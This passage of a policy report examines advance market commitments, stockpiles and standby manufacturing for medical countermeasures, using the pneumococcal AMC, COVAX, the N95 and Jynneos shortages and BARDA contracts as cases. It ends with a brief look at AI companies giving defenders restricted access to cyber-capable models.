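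The program's work on COVID-19 tests suggests that funding achieves less without the other support that vaccines received. The National Institutes of Health spent $1.5 billion on push funding, which led to 32 authorizations and hundreds of millions of tests. But the FDA did not remove regulatory obstacles as it had for vaccines, and home tests that also detected flu came late. One maker, Lucira, filed for bankruptcy the week its combined test was authorized, and partly blamed the wait.

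Project NextGen, a $5 billion federal program that began in April 2023, was the closest attempt to repeat Operation Warp Speed. It aimed to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, but it relied mostly on ordinary development awards without advance purchases. D'Souza and colleagues warned that its broad scope and limited budget put it at risk of drifting from its goals.

Kendall Hoyt, one of D'Souza's co-authors, recommends the approach for urgent problems that markets can't solve, according to Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024). Robertson and Wu add that planners should first check whether the basic science is ready (*How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, 2023).

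A vaccine against an engineered germ might pass both tests and still not justify early mass production. If the chance of an attack during the three months saved is 1%, the expected gain from the earlier example falls from $19.5 billion to $195 million, less than the expected waste of $840 million. Without an emergency under way, a government would do better to pay for trials and the ability to start production quickly, and to make only a small stock of doses.

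## Advance market commitments: promising to buy before the product exists

During Operation Warp Speed, the government paid most companies before their products were ready. Under an advance market commitment, a company receives nothing until it has a product that meets a published specification and a customer who wants it. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. Donors would promise to top up the price of a future vaccine, and its maker would agree to keep selling it at close to production cost.

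### How much to promise

A binding price solves the hold-up problem, in which a strong buyer pushes the price down once a company has spent its development money, but only if the price is high enough. Let K be the cost of development, p the chance of success, Q the number of doses in the promise and c the cost of making one dose. The company spends K in any case but earns (P − c) × Q only if it succeeds, so the lowest price P at which it breaks even on average is

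P = c + K / (pQ)

Suppose developing a vaccine costs $100 million and has a 25% chance of success. A donor promises to buy 100 million doses if it works, and each dose costs $2 to make. On average the company sells 25 million doses, so it needs $4 from each to recover its $100 million, and the price must be at least $6. At that price, the donor pays a subsidy of $400 million on top of the production cost if the vaccine works and nothing if it fails. The average subsidy is $100 million, the same as a grant covering the development cost.

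The company also has to wait for its money. If eight years pass between the spending and the sales, and investors want a return of 10% a year after allowing for the risk of failure, the price rises to $10.57. At 20% a year, which a start-up's investors might well demand, it rises to $19.20. The start-up's price is very high for a government that can borrow at 3%. At that rate, the average subsidy of $430 million, paid eight years from now, is worth about $340 million today, more than three times the grant.

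*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) estimates that to make a newly discovered drug worth $10 million more to its developer, a government would have to add about $109 million to its purchase commitment for immune conditions and $469 million for heart disease. Because the company has to develop the drug first, a dollar promised on approval is worth about nine cents at discovery for an immune drug and two cents for a heart drug.

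Donors usually want several companies to try, but each rival reduces the others' expected sales. If two identical companies enter and share the order when both succeed, each needs $6.57 a dose rather than the $6 a single company needs, ignoring the cost of waiting. The chance of getting a vaccine rises from 25% to 44%. With four companies, the price is $7.85 and the chance is 68%. The average subsidy rises in proportion to the number of companies, to $200 million with two and $400 million with four.

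In practice the donor knows neither K nor p and can't control how many companies enter. If the price is too low, no company starts work, and the donor spends nothing but takes years to find out.

### Why a nearly finished vaccine needs a different promise

A promise to buy suits a vaccine that nobody has developed yet. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) shows that the same promise can be useless for a vaccine that is almost ready. By then the company has already spent most of its development money, and the main decision left is how large a factory to build.

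In the model, the company builds the factory and then bargains with the donor over how to split the gains. If the company keeps half, it pays the whole cost of the factory for half the benefit. It therefore builds too little, as though factory space cost twice as much.

A fixed fund that pays a top-up on each dose until the money runs out gives a company no reason to build a larger factory. A larger factory would let it collect the entire fund sooner, but as long as the unspent money earns interest, the payments are worth the same either way. This can hold even when several companies compete.

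The table applies the model to invented numbers. The donor would pay up to $10 for the first dose each year and 5 cents less for each additional million. A dose costs $2 to make and $3 in factory space, and the company keeps half of the gains from bargaining.

| Promise | Doses supplied each year | Top-up, averaged per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million | None |
| Fixed fund, paid per dose until it runs out | 40 million | Any amount |
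| Share of the fund depends on the supply the company commits to | 67 million | $89 million |
| Payment only if the company supplies the full amount worth making | 100 million | $90 million |

The all-or-nothing contract gets one and a half times as many doses as the supply-linked one for almost the same money. But it is harder to use, because the donor has to know how much is worth making, and the company knows its costs better than the donor does.

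Kremer, Levin and Snyder advised on the design of the first real commitment, and their expert group recommended switching from a plain fund to one linked to supply. Their model therefore supports advice they had already given, though its logic doesn't depend on their involvement.

For a vaccine that is still far off, the plain fund works well, because the company is deciding whether to start at all and a large enough lump sum will persuade it. But the company may develop a product that meets the specification and that nobody wants. The donor is badly placed to refuse it, because when the money is locked in a fund, the donor and the company can both gain by agreeing to release it for a useless vaccine. Kremer and colleagues would therefore leave the decision to the countries that use the vaccine and charge them a small copayment. A health ministry that has to pay even a few cents for a useless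 vaccine won't order it, and without orders the company gets no top-up.

### The parts of a real contract

Gavi, an alliance that helps lower-income countries buy vaccines, launched the first advance market commitment in 2009. It covered vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that is the leading cause of severe pneumonia. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought the vaccines. Gavi's *How it works* describes the main terms.

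| Part | Pneumococcal terms | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A product profile set minimum technical criteria | Paying for the wrong vaccine |
| Independent judge | A separate committee decided whether each vaccine met the profile | A buyer that finds fault to avoid paying |
| Top-up price | $7.00 a dose for about the first fifth of a company's doses | A company that never recovers its investment |
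| Capped later price | At most $3.50 a dose for the rest | A vaccine that poor countries can't afford once the subsidy ends |
| Supply obligation | A set number of doses a year for ten years | A small factory that collects a large subsidy |
| Expiry | A fund of $1.5 billion and ten-year supply agreements | An open-ended bill |

Each company's share of the fund depended on how many doses it committed to supply each year. Gavi wanted 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to 50 million could claim a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. That was enough to add $3.50 to the price of about 107 million of the 500 million doses it would supply over ten years, an average of 75 cents across all 500 million.

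At the later price of $3.50 each, the 500 million doses would cost another $1.75 billion, nearly five times the top-up. The donors' $1.5 billion therefore covered only a small part of the bill, and Gavi and the countries had to pay the rest. *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)* reports that pneumococcal vaccines took up about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020.

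The contract also guaranteed the price much more firmly than the quantity. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, the standard terms committed the buyer to 20%, 15% and 10% of a company's annual doses in the first three years. That adds up to less than half of one year's supply over ten years, so the companies carried most of the risk that countries would not order.

### What the pneumococcal commitment bought

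In 2007, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five each year. Rich countries had used a vaccine since 2000, but it was expensive and did not cover all the strains common in poorer countries. Vaccines that covered those strains were already in late-stage trials, so the donors had chosen a nearly finished product.

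Gavi lists every supply agreement. The table combines those of each company.

| Company | First agreement | Doses committed per year | Share of the fund | Later price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | March 2010 | 72 million | $540 million | $3.50, falling to $3.05 from 2017 |
| Pfizer | March 2010 | 93 million | $697.5 million | $3.50, falling to $2.90 from 2019 |
| Serum Institute of India | June 2020 | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

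The companies supplied 5.5 million doses in 2010 and 176 million in 2017. In 2020, the last year of the commitment, UNICEF bought 139 million, 14% fewer than in 2019 (Precision Vaccinations, 2021). The last contracts run to 2029.

By 2018, nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting all three doses of the vaccine, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The share would have been higher if India had not waited until 2017 and then started in only five states. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports these figures and estimates that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. The commitment itself may have saved fewer, because children might have received some of the vaccines without it.

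### Whether it sped up supply

The consultancy Dalberg, in its final evaluation for Gavi in 2021, found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of new vaccines. The one new vaccine, from the Serum Institute, had also received substantial push funding. Companies did develop multi-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose and helped them expand supply.

The fund was probably too small to pay for a new vaccine. At the FDA's lowest estimate of $500 million for development and a 30% chance of success, a single company would need a subsidy of about $1.7 billion, not counting any return for the time its money is tied up. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, also suggest that the fund may have been too small to speed up research. This case is therefore weak evidence on whether a larger promise would produce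 a vaccine for a disease that has none.

The evidence on deployment is better. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine, which Gavi bought under an advance commitment, with the rotavirus vaccine, which it bought over a similar period without one. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and the world would have lost about 12 million more years of healthy life.

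One comparison isn't conclusive, since the two vaccines differ in other ways. An earlier evaluation, summarized in Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, found that early coverage was three to four times that of two other vaccines, but attributed this partly to several other programs and a strong WHO recommendation. Dalberg thought demand would probably have been high without the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the economists' paper, called for more checks on its estimates.

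Still, the commitment would have been worthwhile even if it deserves only a little of the credit. If it accounts for the whole difference from rotavirus, the $1.5 billion plus the price of the extra doses works out to about $180 per year of healthy life, not counting delivery. If it accounts for only a tenth, the cost is about $1,300. That is still below the WHO's 2009 threshold of $1,638 for a highly cost-effective program in these countries, but the donors could have done better with cheaper health programs.

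Supply also fell short early on. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), reports that shortages of up to 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without access. According to MSF, Pfizer and GSK built only enough capacity to meet their contracts, which relied on forecasts that were too low. Dalberg, however, found that Gavi's forecasts over the whole program tended to be too high, which made manufacturers trust them less.

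UNICEF's tenders probably made the shortages worse. It ordered only 60 million doses a year in the first round and kept back 70% of the fund to attract new suppliers. The theory predicts that companies paid to commit to 60 million doses will build capacity for about that many. No new supplier arrived until 2020, so the reserved money produced no competition for a decade, and for much of that time it produced no doses. A donor could keep a smaller reserve and release it on a fixed date if no new supplier has qualified.

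### Whether it overpaid

Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. MSF argues that this was largely a subsidy for vaccines the companies would have finished anyway, and that both the $7.00 starting price and the $3.50 cap were too high. It blames a lack of data on production costs and a shortage of people with industry experience on the design team. The economists partly agree about the data, since their expert group struggled to narrow down the cost of a dose even after interviewing industry insiders and consultants.

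Their defense is that offering too little would have been a much worse mistake than offering too much. If the price is too high, the donor wastes some money, but if it is too low, companies stay out and children die. Kremer and colleagues compare the $3.50 cap with a $2 cap. If the savings would otherwise go to health programs that cost $1,638 per year of healthy life, the lower price is a mistake when the risk of companies refusing it is above 1.5%. If those programs cost only $150 per year of healthy life, the threshold rises to 25%. The disagreement with MSF therefore depends largely on what else the money could have bought and how likely a refusal was.

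Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, since both kept selling after prices fell. Those continued sales are weak evidence, because a company that has already built its factory will sell at any price above the cost of production. Pfizer's 2018 agreement to supply another 19 million doses a year, at a later price of $2.95, is stronger evidence. The Serum Institute's $2.00 price came ten years after the first contracts, so the donors could not have used it as a guide in 2009.

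The cap was low compared with prices elsewhere. In 2019, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government paid $137. The donors probably overpaid somewhat, but not by enough to outweigh the benefit of even a modest speed-up. Tying the later price to actual costs, which the companies would have to disclose, would be sensible, although some companies might then stay out.

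### COVAX: a promise that joined the queue late

COVAX, the international program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, included an advance market commitment for 92 lower-income countries and territories. It aimed to get them vaccines at the same time as wealthier ones, according to 3ie's *Study of the COVAX Facility and Advance Market Commitment*. Gavi offered manufacturers volume guarantees before regulators had approved their vaccines.

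The pneumococcal commitment had created a new market. In 2020 every rich country wanted COVID-19 vaccines, so companies had plenty of customers, but poorer countries lacked an early place in the queue. Gavi announced $2 billion in funding, about what the US government promised Pfizer alone for its first 100 million doses.

COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. It had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic surged. COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023. About 57% of people in the 92 economies had received a full first course, compared with 67% worldwide.

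A price guarantee is little use to a buyer when a government can block export of the doses. A pandemic commitment would need to reserve production capacity in several countries before an outbreak and have cash ready on the first day.

### Frontier: prepayment first, larger orders later

In 2022, Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier, a commitment to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Like many defenses, carbon removal benefits people who don't pay for it, and it had few customers. Frontier sets no single price and doesn't cap the price of later sales.

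Frontier buys carbon removal in two ways. Young companies can get a prepurchase, typically about $500,000 paid up front for a small amount of removal. This works like a grant, because Frontier bears the loss if the company never delivers. Companies that are further along can get an offtake agreement, in which Frontier commits to buy a large amount at a set price and pays on delivery. The first offtake agreement, with Charm Industrial, was for 112,000 tons for $53 million, or about $473 a ton, with delivery between 2024 and 2030.

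This sequence suits a field in which nobody knows the best method. A prepurchase shows the buyer whether a company can deliver, and an offtake agreement gives lenders a reason to finance a plant. But Frontier has to judge each company itself, so it gives up the main attraction of a commitment, which is that the donor doesn't need to pick winners. Its results so far are mostly contracts, since much of the carbon removal isn't due until later in the decade.

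### Britain's subscriptions for antibiotics

A promise to pay per dose would be a poor way to encourage new antibiotics. Nagar and colleagues explain that doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve to prevent bacterial resistance, and that existing ones are cheap and usually work. A company paid by the dose would want to sell as much as possible of a drug that doctors should use sparingly.

In 2022 England's National Health Service began paying a fixed yearly fee for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. Each company could receive up to £10 million a year, no matter how much of its drug hospitals used. In 2024 the UK adopted a wider scheme that pays £5 million to £20 million a year, depending on a drug's score, under contracts of up to 16 years.

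The pilot showed that a health service can value and buy an antibiotic without paying by volume. It couldn't show whether subscriptions lead to new drugs, because both drugs were already on sale. The fees also look too small to bring about new drugs on their own. The top fee totals £320 million over 16 years, which would justify spending only about £32 million on developing an antibiotic with a one-in-ten chance of success, even ignoring the delay before payment. Britain buys only a small share of the world's medicines, so the model depends on larger countries offering similar deals.

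A subscription works better than a per-dose price for any defense that people hope never to use. A smallpox treatment, for example, is valuable because it is available, even if nobody ever takes it.

### Wrong targets, broken promises and small companies

A donor who writes a specification ten years ahead may get it wrong. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after scientists have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Countries would not order the vaccine because they would have to make a copayment, and this limits the donor's loss. But the company would lose its investment for reasons outside its control, so it would demand a higher price in advance to cover that risk. Specifications for defenses against AI-enabled attacks could go out of date much faster.

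Copayments can also reduce uptake, so they make much less sense for a familiar product than as a test of an unknown one. The pneumococcal program charged countries as little as 20 cents a dose, even though everybody already knew the vaccine was useful. The economists calculate that dropping the charge would have been worthwhile even if it had raised the number of vaccinated children by less than 5%. Full participation by India alone could have added about 53%.

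Politics also affects which products donors target. A company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby for a commitment, and for a specification that excludes its rivals. Politicians prefer successes that arrive while they are in office. Both incentives push donors toward nearly finished products, for which a commitment has the least effect on research. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments at once, some for quick results and some for distant goals.

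The second objection is that a later government may break the promise. In the model, a fund that the donor can spend on something else gives companies no incentive. The pneumococcal donors therefore paid their money to the World Bank, which recorded it as a liability owed under the commitment's terms. That made the money hard for a later government to take back. Ordinary aid has no such protection. Congress appropriated $600 million for Gavi for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but the money wasn't paid out until the administration agreed to release it, as Gavi announced. BARDA's cancelled RNA projects show that even a signed contract can be ended early. The safest commitment is money that an outside institution already holds, but finance ministries like this kind least because they can't use the money for anything else in the meantime.

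Small companies have the most trouble with commitments, as VaxGen's failed anthrax vaccine showed. Large companies can fund the work themselves, which helps explain why Pfizer and GSK took most of the pneumococcal money. Kremer and colleagues describe commitments as a supplement to push funding. In the earlier example, if investors want 20% a year, the donor must promise $19.20 a dose, at an average cost of about $340 million in today's money. If the donor pays half of the development cost up front, the promised price falls to $10.60 and the average cost to about $220 million, but the donor then has to choose which companies get the up-front money.

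## Stockpiles and standby capacity

Even a guaranteed buyer can't use a product that arrives months after people need it. A government can prepare for sudden demand by stockpiling finished product. It can also pay to keep factories, staff and contracts on standby so that manufacturers can make the product quickly.

### What readiness costs each year

A stockpile costs money every year because its contents expire. Suppose a government holds Q courses of a drug that cost P each and keep for L years. If it buys them in equal yearly batches, one batch expires each year and needs replacing, so the steady cost is

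yearly cost = Q × P / L

Stockpiling 10 million courses at $50 each, with a shelf life of five years, costs $100 million a year if a fifth of the stock is replaced annually. A government that bought them all at once would have to pay $500 million every five years, perhaps after voters had forgotten the last emergency. Storage, security and staff are extra, and have recently taken about a third of the US stockpile's spending, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). At that share, the total would be $150 million a year.

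Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manufacturer would keep a factory ready for $30 million a year and could start delivering four months after an order. In an emergency the government pays for the courses either way, since it has to refill an empty stockpile. Leaving storage aside, the factory is $70 million a year cheaper than the stockpile, but deliveries start four months later. If the chance of an emergency is 2% a year, the factory is the better choice unless that delay would do more than $3.5 billion of damage.

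Governments can also combine a stockpile with standby capacity. If patients would need a million courses a month, a stockpile of 4 million lasts until the factory delivers. The stockpile costs $40 million a year and the standby fee is $30 million, for a total of $70 million. No patient goes without treatment as long as the factory starts on time.

The right mix of stockpiles and standby capacity depends on the threat. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, which leaves no time to manufacture an antidote after an attack. The US government therefore keeps containers of antidote around the country, and ASPR reports that more than 90% of Americans live within an hour of one. Nobody knows the strain of a pandemic flu in advance, so BARDA stores bulk ingredients for vaccines against the most likely strains and pays manufacturers to be ready to make vaccines against other strains.

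### How the US stockpile chooses what to hold

The Strategic National Stockpile, which HHS started in 1999, holds vaccines, antibiotics, antidotes and medical equipment for emergencies that exhaust local supplies. It also takes over products that BARDA first paid for, including several for anthrax and smallpox.

A group of experts from HHS and other departments is supposed to review the contents of the Strategic National Stockpile every year. Under the procedure GAO describes, they scored each product on how critical it was, how effective it was, whether it worked against several threats, and how easy it was to store and for health workers to use. They set target quantities from attack scenarios, such as the number of people a release of anthrax might expose. Because federal budgeting takes so long, each review guided purchases three years later.

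From fiscal 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion from its ordinary budgets to stockpile purchases. Nearly three-quarters went to anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, to masks, gloves and other protective equipment. About $1.7 billion went to four anthrax and smallpox products from a single manufacturer. The 2016 review had identified these purchases as necessary to keep production going, so part of the stockpile's budget was already paying for standby capacity.

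The stockpile held less than the recommended quantity of most products in July 2021. ASPR now estimates that it needs $8.2 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029, about twice the $4.0 billion it would get if funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026.

The formula implies two ways to spend less while keeping the same amount in stock. One is to extend the shelf life. The stockpile works with the FDA to test old stock, and replaces it later if it is still good. In the earlier example, extending the shelf life from five years to eight would cut the yearly cost from $100 million to $62.5 million. This works best for products that expire quickly, such as the anthrax vaccine, which lasts four years.

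The other is to rotate stock, which means selling it while hospitals can still use it. If the government could sell each $50 course at half price after four years, the yearly cost would again be $62.5 million. But GAO reported in 2022 that officials had no legal power to sell the stockpile's inventory and had asked Congress for that power. Rotation also works only for products with an everyday market. Hospitals use masks and antibiotics constantly, but they have no routine use for smallpox pills.

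HHS has also paid companies to store supplies and rotate them through their ordinary sales. It ended such contracts in 2017 because they did not seem worth the cost, but resumed them during the pandemic, including for an expensive drug with a short shelf life. Officials told GAO that paying a company to rotate stock generally costs more than it saves for cheap items that keep for years.

### The masks that nobody replaced

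During the 2009 flu pandemic, the national stockpile distributed 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter most airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* gives a figure of about 98 million. Congress had paid for the protective gear with emergency money, and manufacturers urged the government to restock immediately.

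The US never substantially replenished its national stockpile of N95 masks after the 2009 flu pandemic. Snopes' *Was Obama Responsible for N95 Masks Shortage?* reports that government scientists estimated in 2015 that a severe flu outbreak would require at least 1.7 billion N95s. In February 2020 the stockpile had 12 million, less than 1% of that, and another 5 million that might have expired. It shipped about 12 million N95s to the states in March.

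The formula suggests money is only part of the explanation. If a mask costs $1 and lasts five years, holding 1.7 billion masks would cost $340 million a year, about two-thirds of the stockpile's regular budget in 2013. But holding 100 million, roughly the number the stockpile gave out in 2009, would cost $20 million a year, about 4% of that budget.

The Strategic National Stockpile was poorly prepared for the pandemic mainly because of a rule about what to buy. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) explains that the stockpile gave priority to products that nobody could buy commercially. That makes sense when only one city has an emergency, because the government can buy masks commercially and ship them there. In a pandemic, every hospital and country wants masks at once. American hospitals kept little in reserve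 to save money, and states did not keep their own stockpiles, so everyone relied on the same foreign factories.

A government exercise in August 2019 gave officials some warning. It simulated a flu pandemic and found that foreign factories could not meet American demand and that other countries would keep supplies for themselves. HHS circulated the findings in January 2020, the month the first US cases of COVID-19 appeared. The expert group that advised on what to buy had stopped meeting in 2018 during a reorganization, so purchases for the stockpile still followed the 2016 review.

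Stockpiling masks does not guarantee a usable supply either. Canada threw out 2 million N95s a few months before the pandemic after discovering that they had expired five years earlier, according to CJME. Auditors had already found gaps in its records of expiry dates.

The United States then bought on a huge scale. The table uses GAO's figures.

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | Goal set during the pandemic |
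|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 626 million | 300 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |

After these purchases, ASPR expected to pay about $111 million a year to store and maintain the ventilators, or roughly $700 per ventilator. Masks and gloves bought in a single batch will also expire at around the same time.

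ASPR's July 2026 plan again gives priority to products without a commercial market, while helping states build their own stockpiles. That is close to the rule that left the country short of masks. The approach could work this time if states do buy supplies, but they face the same temptation to let stock lapse in quiet years. States also had trouble requesting and receiving supplies during COVID-19 and mpox, and in 2024 GAO found that HHS had still not fixed these problems, according to Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?* (2024).

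### The smallpox vaccine that expired before mpox

Jynneos is a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related and usually milder disease. The United States paid for much of its development and stockpiled it in case of a smallpox attack. The New York Times reported in August 2022 that the stockpile had once held some 20 million doses but had 2,400 usable ones left when mpox reached the country that May, enough for 1,200 people.

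HHS had let the frozen doses expire because it planned to switch to a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life. The plan was sensible because it would lower the yearly cost of every dose, but it was a mistake to stop replacing the old version before the new one was in the warehouse. Keeping even a million doses in date would have protected against a delay at low cost.

The government also owned a large amount of bulk vaccine in Denmark that had to be put into vials before anyone could use it. According to the Times, the manufacturer had promised its filling line to other customers by the time HHS ordered the vials filled. The FDA eventually let health workers inject a fifth of the normal dose into the skin, which stretched the supply. The stockpile also had an older smallpox vaccine, ACAM2000, but its rare severe side effects made it a poor choice for a disease that seldom kills.

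BARDA is now buying the freeze-dried Jynneos, partly to replace the doses used in 2022. ASPR expects the stockpile to take over the purchases in fiscal 2027 at $120 million a year, if Congress provides the money.

### The standby factories of 2012

The 2009 pandemic also persuaded HHS to pay for standby factories. In June 2012 it contracted for three centers that would help develop countermeasures in normal times and make vaccine in an emergency. Initial federal funding was about $400 million: $176 million for a center led by Texas A&M University, $163 million for Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore and $60 million for a Novartis plant in North Carolina. HHS wanted a center to be able to produce 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months.

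In 2020 the government reserved space at Emergent's plants for Operation Warp Speed, in an order worth about $628 million. The Baltimore plant had little experience of large-scale production, yet it had to make two new vaccines at once, Janssen's and AstraZeneca's. Each used a harmless virus that workers grew in living cells, so a trace of one could spoil a batch of the other. In early 2021 AstraZeneca's virus contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors found poor cleaning, inadequate training, and staff who had moved between the two vaccines' areas without proper precautions. Congressional investigators later put the total loss from the plant's quality problems at nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

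In November 2021, BARDA and Emergent ended the contract early, as Pink Sheet's *As Emergent Partnership Dissolves, BARDA Looks To Revamp Post-COVID Pandemic Preparedness* reported. Emergent gave up about $180 million in expected payments. The government had paid for a building and equipment, but not for a workforce that made vaccines at that scale every week.

Novartis's North Carolina plant, which later passed to CSL, makes seasonal flu vaccine every year. Its staff stay in practice, regulators inspect it, and customers other than the government cover much of the cost. This supports the argument by Johnson and colleagues that a factory needs ongoing production to be useful in an emergency. The comparison with Emergent is imperfect because the North Carolina plant did not have to make two unfamiliar products side by side. Emergent might have avoided this accident by making only one, even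 with the same inexperienced staff.

### Contracts signed before the emergency

BARDA's newer arrangements are meant to keep companies ready without paying for idle buildings. One is the industry consortium, whose members accept standard terms in advance. When BARDA wants something, it sends the members a request, and the two sides only have to settle the work and the price. The contracts are other transaction agreements.

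Apadula, in *BARDA's Next Big Investment Play*, describes two recent requests to one such group, the BioMaP-Consortium. One is for more American nitrile glove factories, and the other is to sustain production of the synthetic rubber they use. Funding both makes sense, since the factories can't make gloves without the rubber. Apadula runs a firm that advises bidders and so has some interest in presenting these requests as a major opportunity.

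Signing terms early saves weeks or months of negotiation, but it doesn't make the government's commitment any firmer. HHS cancelled Moderna's bird flu funding even though the first award had come through a consortium.

On August 17, 2026, BARDA published a request for flu vaccine proposals, *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, with bids due October 30. It plans to award several companies five-year contracts, with an option for five more years. Bidders must already have a US license for a flu vaccine, or have applied for one and made flu vaccine at commercial scale. BARDA wants a "warm-base production capacity" that the government does not maintain alone, which applies the lesson of Baltimore.

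Between pandemics, the companies would make and store ingredients, produce trial batches and keep their FDA paperwork up to date. BARDA also asks them to list their filling lines and state which ones they use for other commercial products. It may pay a "disruption fee" to cover the penalties a company owes when government work displaces a customer's order. Such a fee could have helped with Jynneos in 2022.

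The weak point is scale, because BARDA expects a pandemic to require 660 million doses, two for everybody in the country, while Americans normally take about 150 million flu shots a year. That ordinary demand keeps the factories open, and companies have little reason to maintain several times the capacity they can sell. Over its whole life, the contract guarantees each company only $50,000, and anything more depends on later orders. BARDA asks how many doses each line could produce in 180 days, more than twice the 12 weeks in which HHS hopes to have the first pandemic vaccine ready for distribution.

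### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for epidemic vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic virus. That is less than a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took. The G7 countries backed this goal, called the 100 Days Mission, in 2021.

The plan is to do most of the work before the virus appears. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic, and manufacturers would practice making them. When a new member of a family emerged, a company would swap its genetic sequence into the prototype and rely on the earlier safety data. The US National Institutes of Health supports a similar effort covering nine virus families, according to ASPR.

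Recent outbreaks show how much stockpiles and standby capacity help when a candidate vaccine already exists. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak of the Sudan species of Ebola virus, the first trial vaccine doses took 79 days to arrive, and by then there were no patients left. When the virus returned in 2025, a vaccine trial began four days after the government declared the outbreak. In Rwanda in 2024, health workers started giving an experimental Marburg vaccine nine days after the declaration.

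Those are excellent times for starting a trial, but the mission's goals are authorization and mass production. The Sudan and Marburg vaccines were still unlicensed in July 2026, stocks of them are small, and BARDA had yet to begin work on the Bundibugyo species. Giving people a known candidate within 100 days therefore looks achievable, but doing the same for an unfamiliar virus still looks distant.

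Trials are probably the hardest part of vaccine development to shorten. A company can design a vaccine in days, but it takes time for enough volunteers to be exposed to the virus. Regulators could authorize a vaccine sooner if they accepted a blood test as evidence of protection, as they do for flu. For most virus families, scientists don't yet know what the blood test should measure.

### Scaling up when copying is free

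A tool that finds software flaws, or a monitor that checks AI agents for dangerous behavior, needs no factory, so the number of copies drops out of the stockpile formula. Software that nobody updates still expires, as masks do, so the annual cost is the cost of each version divided by the number of years it stays useful. If a monitor costs $5 million to build and new AI models make it unreliable after six months, having a working monitor costs $10 million a year, whether it has ten users or ten million.

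Defenders run short of the resources needed to use a tool, starting with computing power. Each finalist's system in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used about $1,000 of computing and AI models per challenge. At that rate, running one system on 10,000 programs would cost about $10 million. That is affordable, but thousands of organizations might want to do it in the same week after a serious new attack. AI companies can reserve model access for defenders, and a government could pay cloud providers a disruption fee to put defensive work ahead of other customers' work.

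Trained people are harder to keep in reserve. If those 10,000 scans produced 50,000 proposed repairs and each took two hours to review, the reviews would take about 50 working years. Skipping them would be dangerous, because many AI-written patches are wrong even though they pass every automatic test. A list of experts to call in an emergency has the same weakness as the Baltimore plant, because people who haven't worked on a program recently need time to relearn it. Paying the developers who maintain important software all year would keep them familiar with it.

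Testing and installation take longest, especially for hospitals and water companies, which can rarely switch their equipment off. The standby capacity worth buying is a test copy of the system, an agreed time for urgent repairs, and a crew that installs ordinary updates every month.

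## AI companies' money and tools for defenders

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began giving defenders early, restricted or subsidized access to them, which is a form of in-kind push funding. Because the models already exist, the money goes to computing, training and technical help rather than to trials or factories.

### Project Glasswing

Early in 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model off the market because attackers could use these abilities too. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing to let selected defenders use the model first. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it offered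 places to about 150 more if they met its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

In August Anthropic began putting a successor model, Claude Mythos 5, inside security products. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot instruct the model directly, which makes misuse much harder. Anthropic also has a program for vetted security professionals, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels of access the company introduced in October.

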